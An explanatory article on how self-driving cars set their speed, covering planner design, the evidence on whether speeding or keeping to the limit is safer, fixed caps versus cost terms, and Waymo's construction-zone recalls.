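# Speed limits for self-driving cars: fixed rules, learned driving and emergency exceptions

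## How a self-driving car chooses its speed

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. It calculates many times a second how fast the car should travel, and nearly every public road has a legal speed limit. Human drivers exceed the limit so often that other drivers barely notice. Programmers have to decide in advance whether the car should ever do the same, and their decision applies to every car that runs the software.

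The choice of speed may depend on the situation. For example, on a dry, open road with a 55 mph limit, every other car might be doing 65. If there is no emergency, the automated car can hold 55 and let the others pass, or it can match their speed. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that American drivers know they are unlikely to get a ticket unless they exceed the limit by more than 10 mph, and have come to think they should drive 10 mph over it.

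A car merging onto a 65 mph freeway may need to reach 68 mph for a few seconds to enter a closing gap cleanly. It could brake on the ramp instead, which is lawful but possibly more dangerous. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a spokeswoman for Waymo, the former Google project that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, said its cars would stay at or below 65 on freeways "but sometimes it might go to say, 68."

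If a passenger has chest pain and the hospital is ten minutes away at the speed limit, a human driver might well speed on a clear road. In a robotaxi, a taxi with nobody at the wheel, the passenger can ask for help. Waymo tells riders to call Support, from the app or inside the car, with any urgent needs. This connects them to remote support, company staff who can speak to the rider and give the car guidance from a distance.

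These cases differ in how long the car would speed, who would benefit, and what the software could check for itself. On the open road, every car in the fleet would speed daily for as long as the surrounding traffic did, perhaps for the whole journey. The time saved is small, about 100 seconds over ten miles at 65 mph instead of 55. Whether speeding with traffic also makes the car safer is disputed. At the merge, the car would speed for a few seconds, and its sensors can measure the gap that is supposed to justify doing so. The chest pain might justify the most speeding, since a life may be at stake, but a radar aimed at the road cannot confirm that the pain is real. The benefit also goes to one person, while pedestrians and other drivers face the added risk.

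### From the road sign to the pedals

A Waymo car travelling at 35 mph towards a point where the limit drops to 25 mph is a convenient example, because Waymo has described its system in some detail.

The car can get the new limit from its sensors or from a map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that cameras read the signs, lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplies the three-dimensional shape of the street, and radar tracks how fast things are moving. Before Waymo opens service in a city, its staff drive the streets by hand and build a map that includes speed limits, lane lines and traffic signals (Waymo, 2020). The car matches this map to live sensor data to work out where it is, so it can have the 25 limit before the sign comes into view. But maps go out of date, and roadworks bring temporary limits. Waymo treats the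 map as an input alongside the sensors, and its *Past the limit* (2023) notes that school-zone and construction-zone limits also affect how its cars drive.

From these inputs, the software derives the detected limit, the speed limit it takes to be in force, which can be wrong. In 2026 the Belgian mobility organisation johanna.be tested Full Self-Driving, the system with which a Tesla steers, brakes and accelerates while its driver watches. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, the screen showed 50 in 90% of the 30 km/h zones, even when the system had correctly read a 30 sign moments earlier. A car programmed never to exceed the limit can therefore still speed if the detected limit is too high.

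The detected limit then goes to the planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. In a simple planner the target speed is the lowest of several ceilings:

v = min(v_limit, v_bend, v_sight, v_gap)

Here v_limit is the detected limit, v_bend is the fastest speed at which the car can take the curve ahead, v_sight is the fastest speed from which it can stop within the road it can see is clear, and v_gap is the fastest speed that keeps it a safe distance behind the vehicle in front. In a traffic jam, v_gap is the lowest of the four, so the posted limit has no effect. On an empty straight road, v_limit is usually the lowest, and the debate over whether automated cars should speed is about that term alone.

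The planner outputs a trajectory, a list of future positions with a time attached to each, so the trajectory also specifies the car's speed. Positions a tenth of a second apart are spaced 1.56 metres apart at 35 mph and 1.12 metres apart at 25 mph. If the limit drops from 35 to 25 mph, the car has to start braking a distance d = (v₀² − v₁²) / 2a before the change to reach the new limit at 25 mph, where v₀ and v₁ are the old and new speeds and a is the braking rate. With gentle braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, this takes about 40 metres and three seconds.

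Waymo's planner uses a large neural network instead of a short formula like the one above. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes how the network, trained as a whole, takes in sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate layer of software then checks each trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the trajectory breaks one. Waymo contrasts this with a pure end-to-end design, in which one network turns camera pixels directly into steering commands and engineers have trouble seeing how it reached them. Engineers have an obvious place to cap the speed in the checking layer, but not in a pure end-to-end network, where the treatment of the limit is spread across the learned weights.

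In the last step, a controller compares the car's actual speed with the planned speed many times a second and adjusts the motor and brakes to close the difference. It sends these commands electronically, so the pedals don't have to move.

### Who answers for the speed

The standards body SAE International publishes a scale that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, software steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take the wheel when alerted. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within a defined area or set of conditions and needs no human to take over. Most of the dispute over speeding concerns Level 2, also called a supervised system, and Level 4, also called a driverless car.

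A supervised system leaves the driver's legal responsibility largely unchanged. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the man at the wheel said that Full Self-Driving had been in control. According to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*, the police replied that when you use such technology, you are "still legally responsible for operating your vehicle safely." Tesla's system is Level 2, so the driver has to stay engaged for the whole trip and is responsible for correcting the car's speed.

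On 6 November 2026, two California Highway Patrol cars were weaving across a freeway to slow the traffic behind them, a manoeuvre called a traffic break, because workers were standing in the road ahead. A Waymo robotaxi tried to pass them in the left lane. A human driver could have expected a ticket, but Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* noted that there was "no driver to cite."

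The state acted against the company instead. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone the day before the traffic break, and on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every city that had them. The department said it imposed the ban because the cars had repeatedly driven into work zones, but it could use the same power to penalize speeding. A ban is a much heavier penalty than a fine, but it also takes longer to impose. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* traces the problem to May, when Waymo paused freeway service over similar incidents. Waymo recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, four months before the ban.

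Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, thinks the absence of a driver also changes the moral comparison. In Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?*, he points out that tickets and the threat of jail deter people but not automated cars. A driver who goes 10 over the limit personally risks punishment, while a company that programs its cars to do the same makes that decision for thousands of cars.

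### Legal limit, safe speed and traffic speed

People arguing about speeding cars often confuse speeds that should be distinguished. The legal limit is the maximum speed the law sets for a stretch of road, usually posted on a sign, though roadworks or a school zone can lower it temporarily. In a traffic break, patrol cars set the pace regardless of the posted limit.

A car's safe speed depends on what it would have to do if something went wrong. Koopman points out that the appropriate speed varies with the road, its condition and the weather, so it is not always the posted limit. A small difference in speed can determine whether a car stops in time. In an example from Waymo's 2023 article, drivers with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds brake hard for an object ahead. At 30 mph, the car needs 86 feet and stops just short of the object. At 35 mph, it needs 110 feet and is still moving at 20.8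 mph when it reaches the object. If fog hides everything beyond 60 feet, 30 mph is also too fast, even on a street signed for 30. Many jurisdictions make it an offence to drive too fast for the conditions, even below the limit.

Traffic speed is the speed of the surrounding vehicles, whether or not it is legal. Waymo's cars have used their own sensors to measure it, making over a million observations on ordinary streets in Phoenix and San Francisco. Campolettano et al. (2025) found that between 33% and 49% of human drivers were speeding, depending on the road. The 85th-percentile speed, which 85% of vehicles do not exceed, was 3.6 to 7.2 mph above the limit. Waymo has a commercial interest in showing that people speed, but the paper went through peer review, and it reports milder speeding than the folklore that everybody drives 10 mph over the limit. A car going that fast on these streets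 would be faster than most of the traffic, though such speeds may be common on highways.

Distinguishing the legal limit, the traffic speed and the safe speed clarifies the opening cases. On the open road the legal limit is 55 and the traffic speed is 65, and people disagree about which is closer to the safe speed. At the merge the safe speed may briefly be slightly above the legal limit, because it depends on a moving gap in traffic. A passenger's chest pain changes none of the three speeds. The road and the brakes are the same as before, and only the value of arriving sooner has increased. An argument for speeding to hospital therefore has to show that the time saved justifies a real increase in danger, which is harder than showing that the car would be safer going faster.

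### Google in 2014 and Delphi in 2015

The dispute dates back to about the time of the first public rides in these cars. In August 2014 the Reuters journalist Paul Ingrassia rode for 25 minutes around Mountain View, California, in the back of a Lexus that Google had converted to drive itself, with a test driver ready to take over. His report was carried in full by Claims Journal (2014). The car did not speed, but Dmitri Dolgov, then the project's lead software engineer and now co-chief executive of Waymo, told him that it could go up to 10 mph above the limit when traffic conditions warranted, because keeping to the limit among much faster cars can be dangerous. Dolgov referred to research but named no study. But a spokesman for Britain's transport department said in BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit* (2014) that limits "will still apply to driverless cars".

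Google soon changed its public position. By December 2015, it was arguing that a driverless car should go the speed limit and rejecting the claim that this made its cars unsafe, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should driverless vehicles break the law to increase safety?* Raj Rajkumar, who directed an automated-driving laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, conceded that when a car does this on a highway, "pretty much everybody on the road is just zipping past you."

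The car-parts supplier Delphi had tried it that spring over a much longer distance. Its modified Audi Q5 drove about 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York, 99% of them under automated control, with a person in the driver's seat. In *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*, Durbin (2015) reported that the car never exceeded the limit, even when everyone else did, and that other motorists responded with "a few hateful gestures". The person in the driver's seat stepped in at a construction zone, and again when the car would not move over for police stopped on the shoulder. Work zones and police cars were still the problem eleven years later, when California closed its freeways to Waymo. A single trip provides little evidence about crash risk.

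Alain Kornhauser, who directs the transportation program at Princeton University, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* that driving laws come with a "wink": the sign reads 55 mph, but everyone knows that 9 over is fine. He suggests putting 64 on the sign instead, which would spare programmers from having to guess at an unwritten rule. This would work only if human drivers did not then exceed 64 as they now exceed 55.

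Waymo's policy in 2026 is to follow the posted limit, though its cars may exceed it slightly for purposes such as changing lanes. Tesla's supervised system can exceed the limit to match traffic. SlashGear reports that in July 2026 Tesla removed the setting that let drivers cap how far above the limit the car could go.

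## Whether keeping up with traffic is safer than keeping to the limit

On a 55 mph road where everyone else is doing 65, a car that matches them takes longer to stop and hits harder than one doing 55. People who want automated cars to keep up with traffic reply that a slow car among fast ones is a hazard. Influencers taking part in Tesla's limited robotaxi launch have defended the cars' speeding on those grounds, according to Sherwood News. Both claims can be true, so which speed is safer depends on which effect is larger on a given road.

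### Stopping distance and impact

A car covers some distance while its driver or computer reacts, and more while the brakes work. With v for speed, t for reaction time and a for the braking rate, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

Suppose a car takes 0.7 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.6 g, or 5.9 metres per second squared. At 55 mph (24.6 metres per second), it travels 17.2 metres before braking begins and 51.4 metres while braking, for a total of 68.6 metres. At 65 mph, it travels 20.3 metres before braking and 71.8 metres while braking, for a total of 92.1 metres. If a lorry has shed its load 69 metres ahead, a car doing 55 mph stops just short of it, while a car doing 65 mph reaches it at 37 mph.

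A computer may react sooner than a person, but it cannot shorten the braking distance, which depends on the tyres and the road. Even with no reaction time, a car at 65 mph would need 72 metres to stop, more than a human driver needs at 55 mph.

The severity of an impact also increases faster than speed. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so going from 55 to 65 mph raises speed by 18% and energy by 40%. *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, 2025) collects injury estimates for streets with a 30 mph limit. A pedestrian's risk of serious injury is 22% when struck at 30 mph and 45% at 40 mph. For a cyclist, the risk rises from 9% to 22%. In a head-on crash between two cars, it is 9% if both are doing 30 mph, 18% if one is doing 40, and 32% if both are.

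### The Power Model

Those figures apply once a collision is happening. To estimate how speed changes the number of collisions as well, road-safety researchers mostly use a formula that the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson tested in 1981 against crash counts from before and after changes to Swedish speed limits. It is known as the Power Model:

crashes after = crashes before × (speed after / speed before)^x

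Speed here means the average speed of all traffic on a road. Nilsson reasoned from kinetic energy that the exponent x should be about 2 for all injury crashes, 3 for fatal and serious crashes together, and 4 for fatal crashes. From this, SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, derives the rule of thumb that fatal crashes rise by roughly 40% when average speed rises by 10%.

Nilsson's data came from fast Swedish roads. Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, later fitted the model to 526 estimates from 115 studies in *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (2009). He found that speed has a weaker effect in towns than on rural roads and freeways, and gave each setting its own version of the model. *Using Speed-Crash Models Appropriately* (Frith and Tate, 2024), a guide for road engineers, lists an exponent for fatal crashes of 4.1 on rural roads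 and freeways (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 5.3) and 2.6 in towns (0.3 to 4.9).

If all the traffic on a rural road speeds up from 55 to 65 mph, an exponent of 4.1 implies 98% more fatal crashes, with an interval of 62% to 142%. If traffic in a town speeds up from 30 to 35 mph, the best estimate is 49% more fatal crashes, but the interval runs from a 5% increase to more than a doubling.

The newest re-estimate for all roads is higher. In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) used only studies with data from after 2000 in which the speed limit or its enforcement had changed but the road had not. They estimated exponents of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. Because they had just 18 estimates for deaths and did not separate urban from rural roads, their exponents do not replace the older pair.

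Elvik and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve, in which each extra kilometre per hour multiplies deaths by e^0.08, or about 1.08. For a rise from 55 to 65 mph, the curve gives 3.6 times as many deaths, compared with 2.5 times using the exponent of 5.5. Neither estimate is very reliable at that speed. When they chained their estimates, slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h appeared to eliminate almost all road deaths. They called this implausible and put more weight on roads where traffic had started at 95 km/h or less, which is below 65 mph (105 km/h). For the open-road case, the cautious estimate is that fatal crashes nearly double.

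Elvik and colleagues suspect that better cars have strengthened the link between speed and crashes, because a car with emergency braking may be able to avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas an older car would have crashed at both speeds. They warn that few data points support this. If they are right, a small difference in speed matters more for an automated car that brakes well than for an old car with a slow driver.

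The Power Model describes what happens when everyone speeds up, but one automated car barely changes the average speed. The best-known evidence on single cars comes from South Australia, where Craig Kloeden and his colleagues reconstructed the speeds of cars that had crashed and compared them with the speeds of cars that had not. On urban roads with a 60 km/h limit, the risk of a crash that put someone in hospital doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit. On rural roads, it doubled at 10 km/h above the average speed and was nearly six times as high at 20 km/h above it.

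Ezra Hauer, a Canadian traffic-safety researcher, objected that Kloeden's team had not controlled for the kind of person who speeds, and that their method of calculating risk could inflate the result. Elvik and colleagues accepted both points, reanalysed the data with another method and still found that risk rose with speed, though perhaps slightly less steeply than for traffic as a whole. The published Australian risk figures probably still rise too steeply with speed. Frith and Tate report that models of this kind tend to predict much larger crash reductions than real changes in speed have produced, and that the Power Model comes closer.

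### The case against the slow car

The opposing argument goes back to David Solomon, a researcher at the US Bureau of Public Roads. His *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964) measured risk as the number of vehicles involved in accidents per 100 million miles driven at a given speed. He took the speeds of the crashed vehicles from accident reports and measured how fast other people were driving on the same roads. According to OOIDA's *Differential speed limits make roads less safe* (2018), the study covered 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of rural highway in 11 states. Vehicles going 10 to 15 mph slower than the average were much more likely to be in an accident. OOIDA has a stake in the matter, since it represents American truck drivers and cites Solomon to argue against giving trucks a lower limit than cars.

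A slow car can cause trouble because faster cars keep catching up with it. If a lane carries 1,000 cars an hour at 65 mph, each mile of the lane has about 15 cars. Around 150 of them an hour will overtake a car doing 55 in the next lane, while none will overtake a car doing 65. If the slow car is in their own lane, they have to brake or change lanes.

However, Solomon's data are a poor guide to an automated car on a freeway. Accident reports contain estimates of speed made after the crash. If some of these are badly wrong, cars that were travelling at the average speed are counted in the very slow or very fast groups. Few cars drive at those speeds, so a handful of errors is enough to make those speeds look dangerous.

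Turning cars are another problem, because a driver who brakes to turn into a farm track and gets hit from behind may be counted as a slow driver. Researchers in Indiana later measured speeds with detectors in the road surface and found that turning manoeuvres accounted for about 44% of the accidents they observed. Turning doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because with those accidents left out, vehicles far from the average speed, in either direction, were still 6 to 21 times more likely to crash than vehicles close to it. But people who drive far below the speed of traffic may be drunk, lost or have a failing engine, so their crash risk may not apply to an automated car holding 55.

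Kloeden's urban data do not settle whether driving slowly is dangerous. In the 1997 study, none of the four vehicles in the slowest group had crashed, compared with 29 of the 234 travelling at about 60 km/h, but four vehicles are too few to support a firm conclusion. The doubling of risk with every additional 5 km/h applies only above the limit.

Supporters of matching the traffic often cite a different finding, that roads where speeds vary more have more crashes. *Review of Speed and road crashes relationship in low-and-middle-income countries* (Fondzenyuy et al., 2025) found support for it in poorer countries too, though nobody has established how strong the effect is there. This doesn't mean slow drivers are to blame, because a spread of speeds can make a road deadlier even when the slowest cars are the safest on it. On Elvik's exponential curve, a car travelling 10 km/h above the average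 speed has 2.2 times the fatal risk of an average car, and a car 10 km/h below has 0.45 times. Together they average 1.34 times, a third more than two cars at the average speed.

This calculation uses only each car's own speed and leaves out overtaking, so it cannot show that a slow car does no harm. The harm looks modest when the difference in speed is 10 mph. A driver approaching from behind then takes 22 seconds to close 100 metres, and if he never looks up, he hits the slower car at a relative speed of 10 mph. At a difference of 40 mph, he has under six seconds. Solomon's finding is a good reason to avoid driving very slowly on a freeway, but a weak reason to exceed the limit by 10 mph.

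After Congress repealed the national maximum speed limit in 1995, American states raised their limits. Each 5 mph added to a state's maximum was associated with an 8% higher death rate on interstates and freeways, according to a study cited by Campolettano and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. This is evidence against the view that differences in speed are the main danger, because raising the limit to match traffic should then have saved lives by letting law-abiding drivers catch up with the rest. On three urban freeways in Texas where the limit went from 55 to 70 mph, the share of cars doing more than 70 rose from 15% to about half within a year, which casts doubt on Kornhauser's idea of posting 64 and expecting people to stop there.

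### Templeton's arithmetic

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about self-driving cars, made a different case for speeding in *Going the Speed Limit*, written in about 2013. He worried mainly that owners would lose patience with a car that kept to 65 mph, stuck in the right-hand lane among merging traffic, while the rest of the freeway did 75. They would eventually switch the system off and drive at 75 themselves. If people drive worse than the software, keeping the car to the limit would then make the road more dangerous.

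Templeton estimated this for 360 million miles of driving. He called his figures for how usefully people spend time in a car arbitrary guesses, and the crash rates for automated cars are also assumptions. The last column below replaces his guess about speed with the Power Model's exponent of 4.1.

| Who drives, and how fast | Hours | Fatal crashes, Templeton | Fatal crashes, exponent 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
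| Automated car at 65 mph | 5.5 million | 1 | 1 |
| Automated car at 75 mph | 4.8 million | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Human driver at 75 mph | 4.8 million | 2 | 2 |

If owners take the wheel for a share s of the miles, a strict policy of keeping the car to the limit leads to (1 − s) + 2s = 1 + s fatal crashes. On Templeton's figures, that policy causes more fatal crashes than letting the car speed once s passes 20%, and he concludes that the speeding car is then better by any measure.

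He counts 20% of a human driver's time as productive, but his total for human drivers mistakenly uses 10%. Correcting this reduces the time lost when humans do all the driving from 494 years to 412, which doesn't affect his conclusion.

His guess about speed matters far more. He supposes that going from 65 to 75 adds only 20% to the automated car's fatal crashes (elsewhere in the article he says 25%), but an exponent of 4.1 implies an 80% increase. With that increase, owners would have to drive 80% of the miles themselves before the strict policy caused more deaths. At the bottom of the exponent's confidence interval, they would have to drive 51% of the miles. At the top, the strict policy would not cause more deaths even if they drove every mile.

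The larger exponent also changes the trade between time and lives. Templeton estimates that holding the car to 65 wastes 36 years of waking time and saves 0.2 of a life, which he converts into 8 years. With that exponent, it saves 0.8 of a life, or 32 years, which is nearly as much as the time wasted. The exponent comes from traffic driven by people, though. Software that never gets distracted might handle speed better than they do, but it would still need more distance to brake when going faster.

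The argument also depends on someone in the car being able to take over the driving. It has some force for a supervised system in a private car, but a robotaxi passenger cannot drive, so an impatient one can only choose a human-driven taxi next time.

### Waymo's count of speeding drivers

Waymo has counted speeding drivers twice, and used the second count to estimate how many lives obeying the limit would save. For the first count, its driverless cars recorded more than a million speeds over ten weekdays in May 2023. Waymo reported that drivers exceeded the limit between 27% and 47% of the time, depending on the road, and were more than 5 mph over it between 7% and 21% of the time. Axios' *Waymo's monitoring your driving speed in San Francisco* reports that the figure for speeding was 33% in San Francisco, and that the 47% came from Phoenix roads with a 35 mph limit. Waymo released these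 numbers a month before California regulators were due to vote on expanding its paid service.

Campolettano and colleagues refined the method for the later count. They used two consecutive dry weekdays in September 2024 and counted only oncoming vehicles, because a Waymo car keeping to the limit may hold up the traffic behind it. They also left out bends and congested stretches. They found that 33% to 49% of drivers were speeding, and 2% to 8% were more than 10 mph over the limit.

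To estimate deaths from speeds, the researchers divided the human drivers' speeds into 12 bands and used Elvik's exponential curve to assign each band a risk. They then repeated the calculation with the speeds of Waymo's own cars on the same roads. The total risk was 27% to 43% lower, depending on the road. Applied to the average number of deaths in 2021 and 2022, that reduction came to 82 lives a year, 75 in greater Phoenix and 7 in San Francisco.

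That is about 30% of the deaths on the streets Campolettano and colleagues studied. Police had recorded speeding as a factor in 28% of fatal collisions in the Phoenix area and 36% in San Francisco, so the estimate would mean preventing nearly every death in which speeding played a part. It is probably high, unless police miss a lot of speeding. A Swedish estimate that applied the same curve more simply, by slowing only speeders and only to the limit, was 20%. But Campolettano and colleagues left out roads with limits of 40 mph or of 50 mph and above, where about half of the two areas' fatal collisions happen.

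All three authors work for Waymo, yet the paper declares no competing interests. Waymo (2025) publicised the result with praise from the director of the Vision Zero Network, which campaigns to end traffic deaths. The risk curve comes from Elvik, who has no such stake, and the paper describes its method in enough detail for others to check.

Saving the 82 lives would require every driver in both places to obey the limit, which a few thousand robotaxis cannot bring about. But the robotaxis may slow some of the drivers behind them. Researchers at VTI, the Swedish transport research institute, estimated that equipping as few as 10% of cars with automatic speed limiting would measurably lower the 85th-percentile speed in ordinary traffic. Bringing that speed close to the limit would require equipping more than 70%.

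### Struck from behind

If keeping to the limit annoys or surprises the drivers behind, it should lead to more rear-end crashes. A 2015 University of Michigan study seemed to show this. It found that automated cars from Google, Delphi and Audi had about twice as many crashes per mile as ordinary cars. The automated cars were not at fault in any of the crashes, and other drivers had often hit them from behind. The Christian Science Monitor blamed the cars' habit of following the rules closely. But the cars had covered only 1.2 million miles, and Brandon Schoettle, a co-author of the study, said they reacted a little faster than people do, "taking drivers behind them off guard". That is a problem with sudden braking, which a car can do whether or not it keeps to the limit.

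Much better data come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint that compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report even trivial bumps to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report them to anyone. The researchers therefore read each account and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, which left 64. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'.

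Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, but there were only 13 such crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The data don't support the idea that people hit Waymo cars from behind more than they hit each other.

Being struck from behind accounts for 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of those involving human drivers. Waymo's share is larger because its cars have so few crashes of other kinds, not because they are struck from behind more often.

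Nobody has compared Waymo cars that keep to the limit with Waymo cars that speed, so it is unknown how much of this is due to keeping to the limit. Kidd told KJZZ (2026), an Arizona radio station, that Waymo's cars follow speed limits and are never drunk or distracted. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, who lists impairment, drowsiness and lapses of attention as human failings behind the gap.

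The results also come from city streets. The Waymo was stopped in 28 of the 64 crashes and was going 25 mph or more in only 8. None happened on a road with a limit above 45 mph, and the researchers excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. The results therefore don't cover the roads where the case for matching traffic is strongest, since freeways have no pedestrians and everyone else may be driving 10 mph faster.

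## The speed limit as a fixed rule

Even where the evidence favours keeping to the speed limit, engineers have to decide how to write it into the planner. They can make it a fixed limit, which the planner may not exceed whatever its other goals, or a cost term, which penalises speeding without forbidding it. On an empty road, both may produce the same driving. They differ when there is a reason to speed, such as faster traffic all around the car.

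### How a cap works

The software starts with the speed limits from the map and the cameras, which may differ. For example, the map may list 65 mph where a camera has just detected a temporary 45 mph sign beside some cones.

The software then has to choose between the two limits. Taking the lower one is cautious and correct here, but the same rule could make the car brake to 35 on an open freeway because a camera picked up the sign for a parallel exit ramp. Always trusting the map avoids that mistake but misses the lower limit at the roadworks. Better software also checks how old the map entry is, whether several camera frames show the same number, and whether the sign applies to the car's own lane.

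Once the software has determined that the speed limit is 45, the planner searches only among speeds at or below it. It never scores a trajectory at 50 or 55, however much time that would save.

A final check compares the speed at each point of the chosen trajectory with the cap and rejects the trajectory if any point is too fast. After an explicit search, this check is a safeguard against bugs. With a neural planner like Waymo's, it may be the only step that is sure to enforce the cap. The car also needs a slower trajectory in reserve, because it cannot simply stop driving when the check rejects one.

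### The limit as a cost term

A planner that uses cost terms adds up the penalties for each possible plan and picks the plan with the lowest total. Suppose the limit is 65 mph and the traffic is doing 75. One penalty grows as the car departs from the traffic speed, and another grows as it exceeds the limit. For speeds v above 65, the total cost is

J(v) = a(v − 75)² + b(v − 65)²

where a is the weight on keeping up and b is the weight on obeying the limit. The cost is lowest where its derivative, 2a(v − 75) + 2b(v − 65), equals zero, which gives

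v = 65 + 10a/(a + b)

With a = 1 and b = 4, the car settles at 67 mph. The total penalty is 80 at that speed, 100 at 65 mph and 400 at 75 mph. Raising b to 9 lowers the speed to 66 mph, and raising it to 99 lowers it to 65.1 mph. The speed gets closer to 65 mph as b grows but never reaches it, because a squared penalty adds almost nothing for the first fraction of a mile per hour over the limit.

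The car's speed also depends on how fast the other traffic is moving. If the traffic speeds up to 85 and the weights stay at 1 and 4, the car drives at 69. A car with a fixed limit stays at 65 in both cases.

Engineers can stop the car from slightly exceeding the limit by using a fixed penalty c for each mile per hour of excess, so that the second term becomes c(v − 65). With a = 1 and traffic at 75, any c of 20 or more keeps the car at exactly 65. But if traffic speeds up to 85, a car with c = 20 will drive at 75, and c would have to be at least 40 to keep it at the limit. A penalty that keeps the car at the limit in ordinary traffic can therefore fail when the incentive to speed is stronger.

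### Duties and consequences

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) compares this engineering choice to a choice between two moral theories. Cost terms resemble consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. Constraints, the mathematical form of a fixed rule, resemble deontology, the view that people must keep certain duties even when breaking them would produce a better result.

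Gerdes and Thornton, both engineers at Stanford, also explain why a very large weight is a poor substitute for a constraint. When one weight is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation becomes unstable, and the car may make abrupt or extreme movements. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that the penalty for wrongly rejecting God is so great that belief is the rational choice. If a car must never hit a pedestrian just to avoid turning sharply, they think programmers should write that as a rule instead of giving the collision a million times the weight of the turn.

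Constraints cause problems when no available action satisfies all of them. In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road. If the programmer has made both lane boundaries absolute, the car stops and stays there, which makes the obstacle larger for the drivers behind. The usual remedy is a slack variable, which lets the planner break a constraint but adds a very large penalty for doing so. The car then breaks the rule only when it has no other option, and by as little as possible.

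Gerdes and Thornton favour constraints for avoiding collisions but lean towards cost terms for traffic law. They observe that people already treat the speed limit as a cost, weighing a quicker journey against the chance and price of a ticket. They add that a driver stuck behind a car doing the limit in the left lane will be just as annoyed if that car is driving itself. They admit that programming a car to bend the law systematically is "somewhat unsettling".

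They cite Google's cars as a precedent, but their two editions differ on when the cars exceed the limit. In the 2015 text, published in the German volume *Autonomes Fahren*, the cars do so "when commanded by the operator". In the 2016 edition, the cars do so if it increases safety, which moves the decision from a person to the software.

Their argument is more convincing for lane markings than for speed. A car may have to cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked van, but it can nearly always obey a speed limit by slowing down. A merge that needs extra speed is one of the few exceptions. The way people weigh the limit is also a poor guide to how heavily a car should weigh it, because drivers balance the time they save against the risk of a ticket, and neither reflects the danger to pedestrians.

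### When the number is wrong or too high

A fixed rule depends on the software having the correct limit. Tesla's system showed limits that were too high in the Belgian test. Software may also detect a limit that is too low and brake unnecessarily in front of other traffic. On a road with no map entry and no sign in view, the software needs a default, and a default that suits a village street will be too low for a rural highway.

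The lower speed limit in a school zone may apply only at certain hours on school days, while a beacon flashes, or when children are present. A map can store the hours, but it will be wrong on a day when the school closes early. If the limit depends on children being present, the car's cameras have to recognise them, and the programmer has to decide whether one teenager at a bus stop counts.

A sudden drop in the limit can make the cap impossible to obey. Slowing from 65 to 45 mph with gentle braking of 1.5 metres per second squared takes 147 metres. If the cameras cannot read the new sign until it is 50 metres away, a car braking that gently will pass it at 59 mph. An absolute cap would leave the planner with no permitted trajectory, and a crude fallback might brake hard in front of a lorry. A slack variable lets the car brake firmly while exceeding the new limit for a few seconds.

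Roadworks have caused Waymo the most trouble. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, for its June recall, describes cars entering freeway construction zones and driving through them "at speed". In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes.

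The filing gives two possible causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and a lower speed cap has no effect if the software has not detected the zone. The software also gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. That is an error in ranking or weighting, and better sign reading would not fix it. Waymo's remedy addressed both causes and made the car slow down whenever it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

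Even so, 11 more Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and mid-November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could operate to avoid closures. Infobae points to the difficulty of matching a premade map to a road that has suddenly changed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

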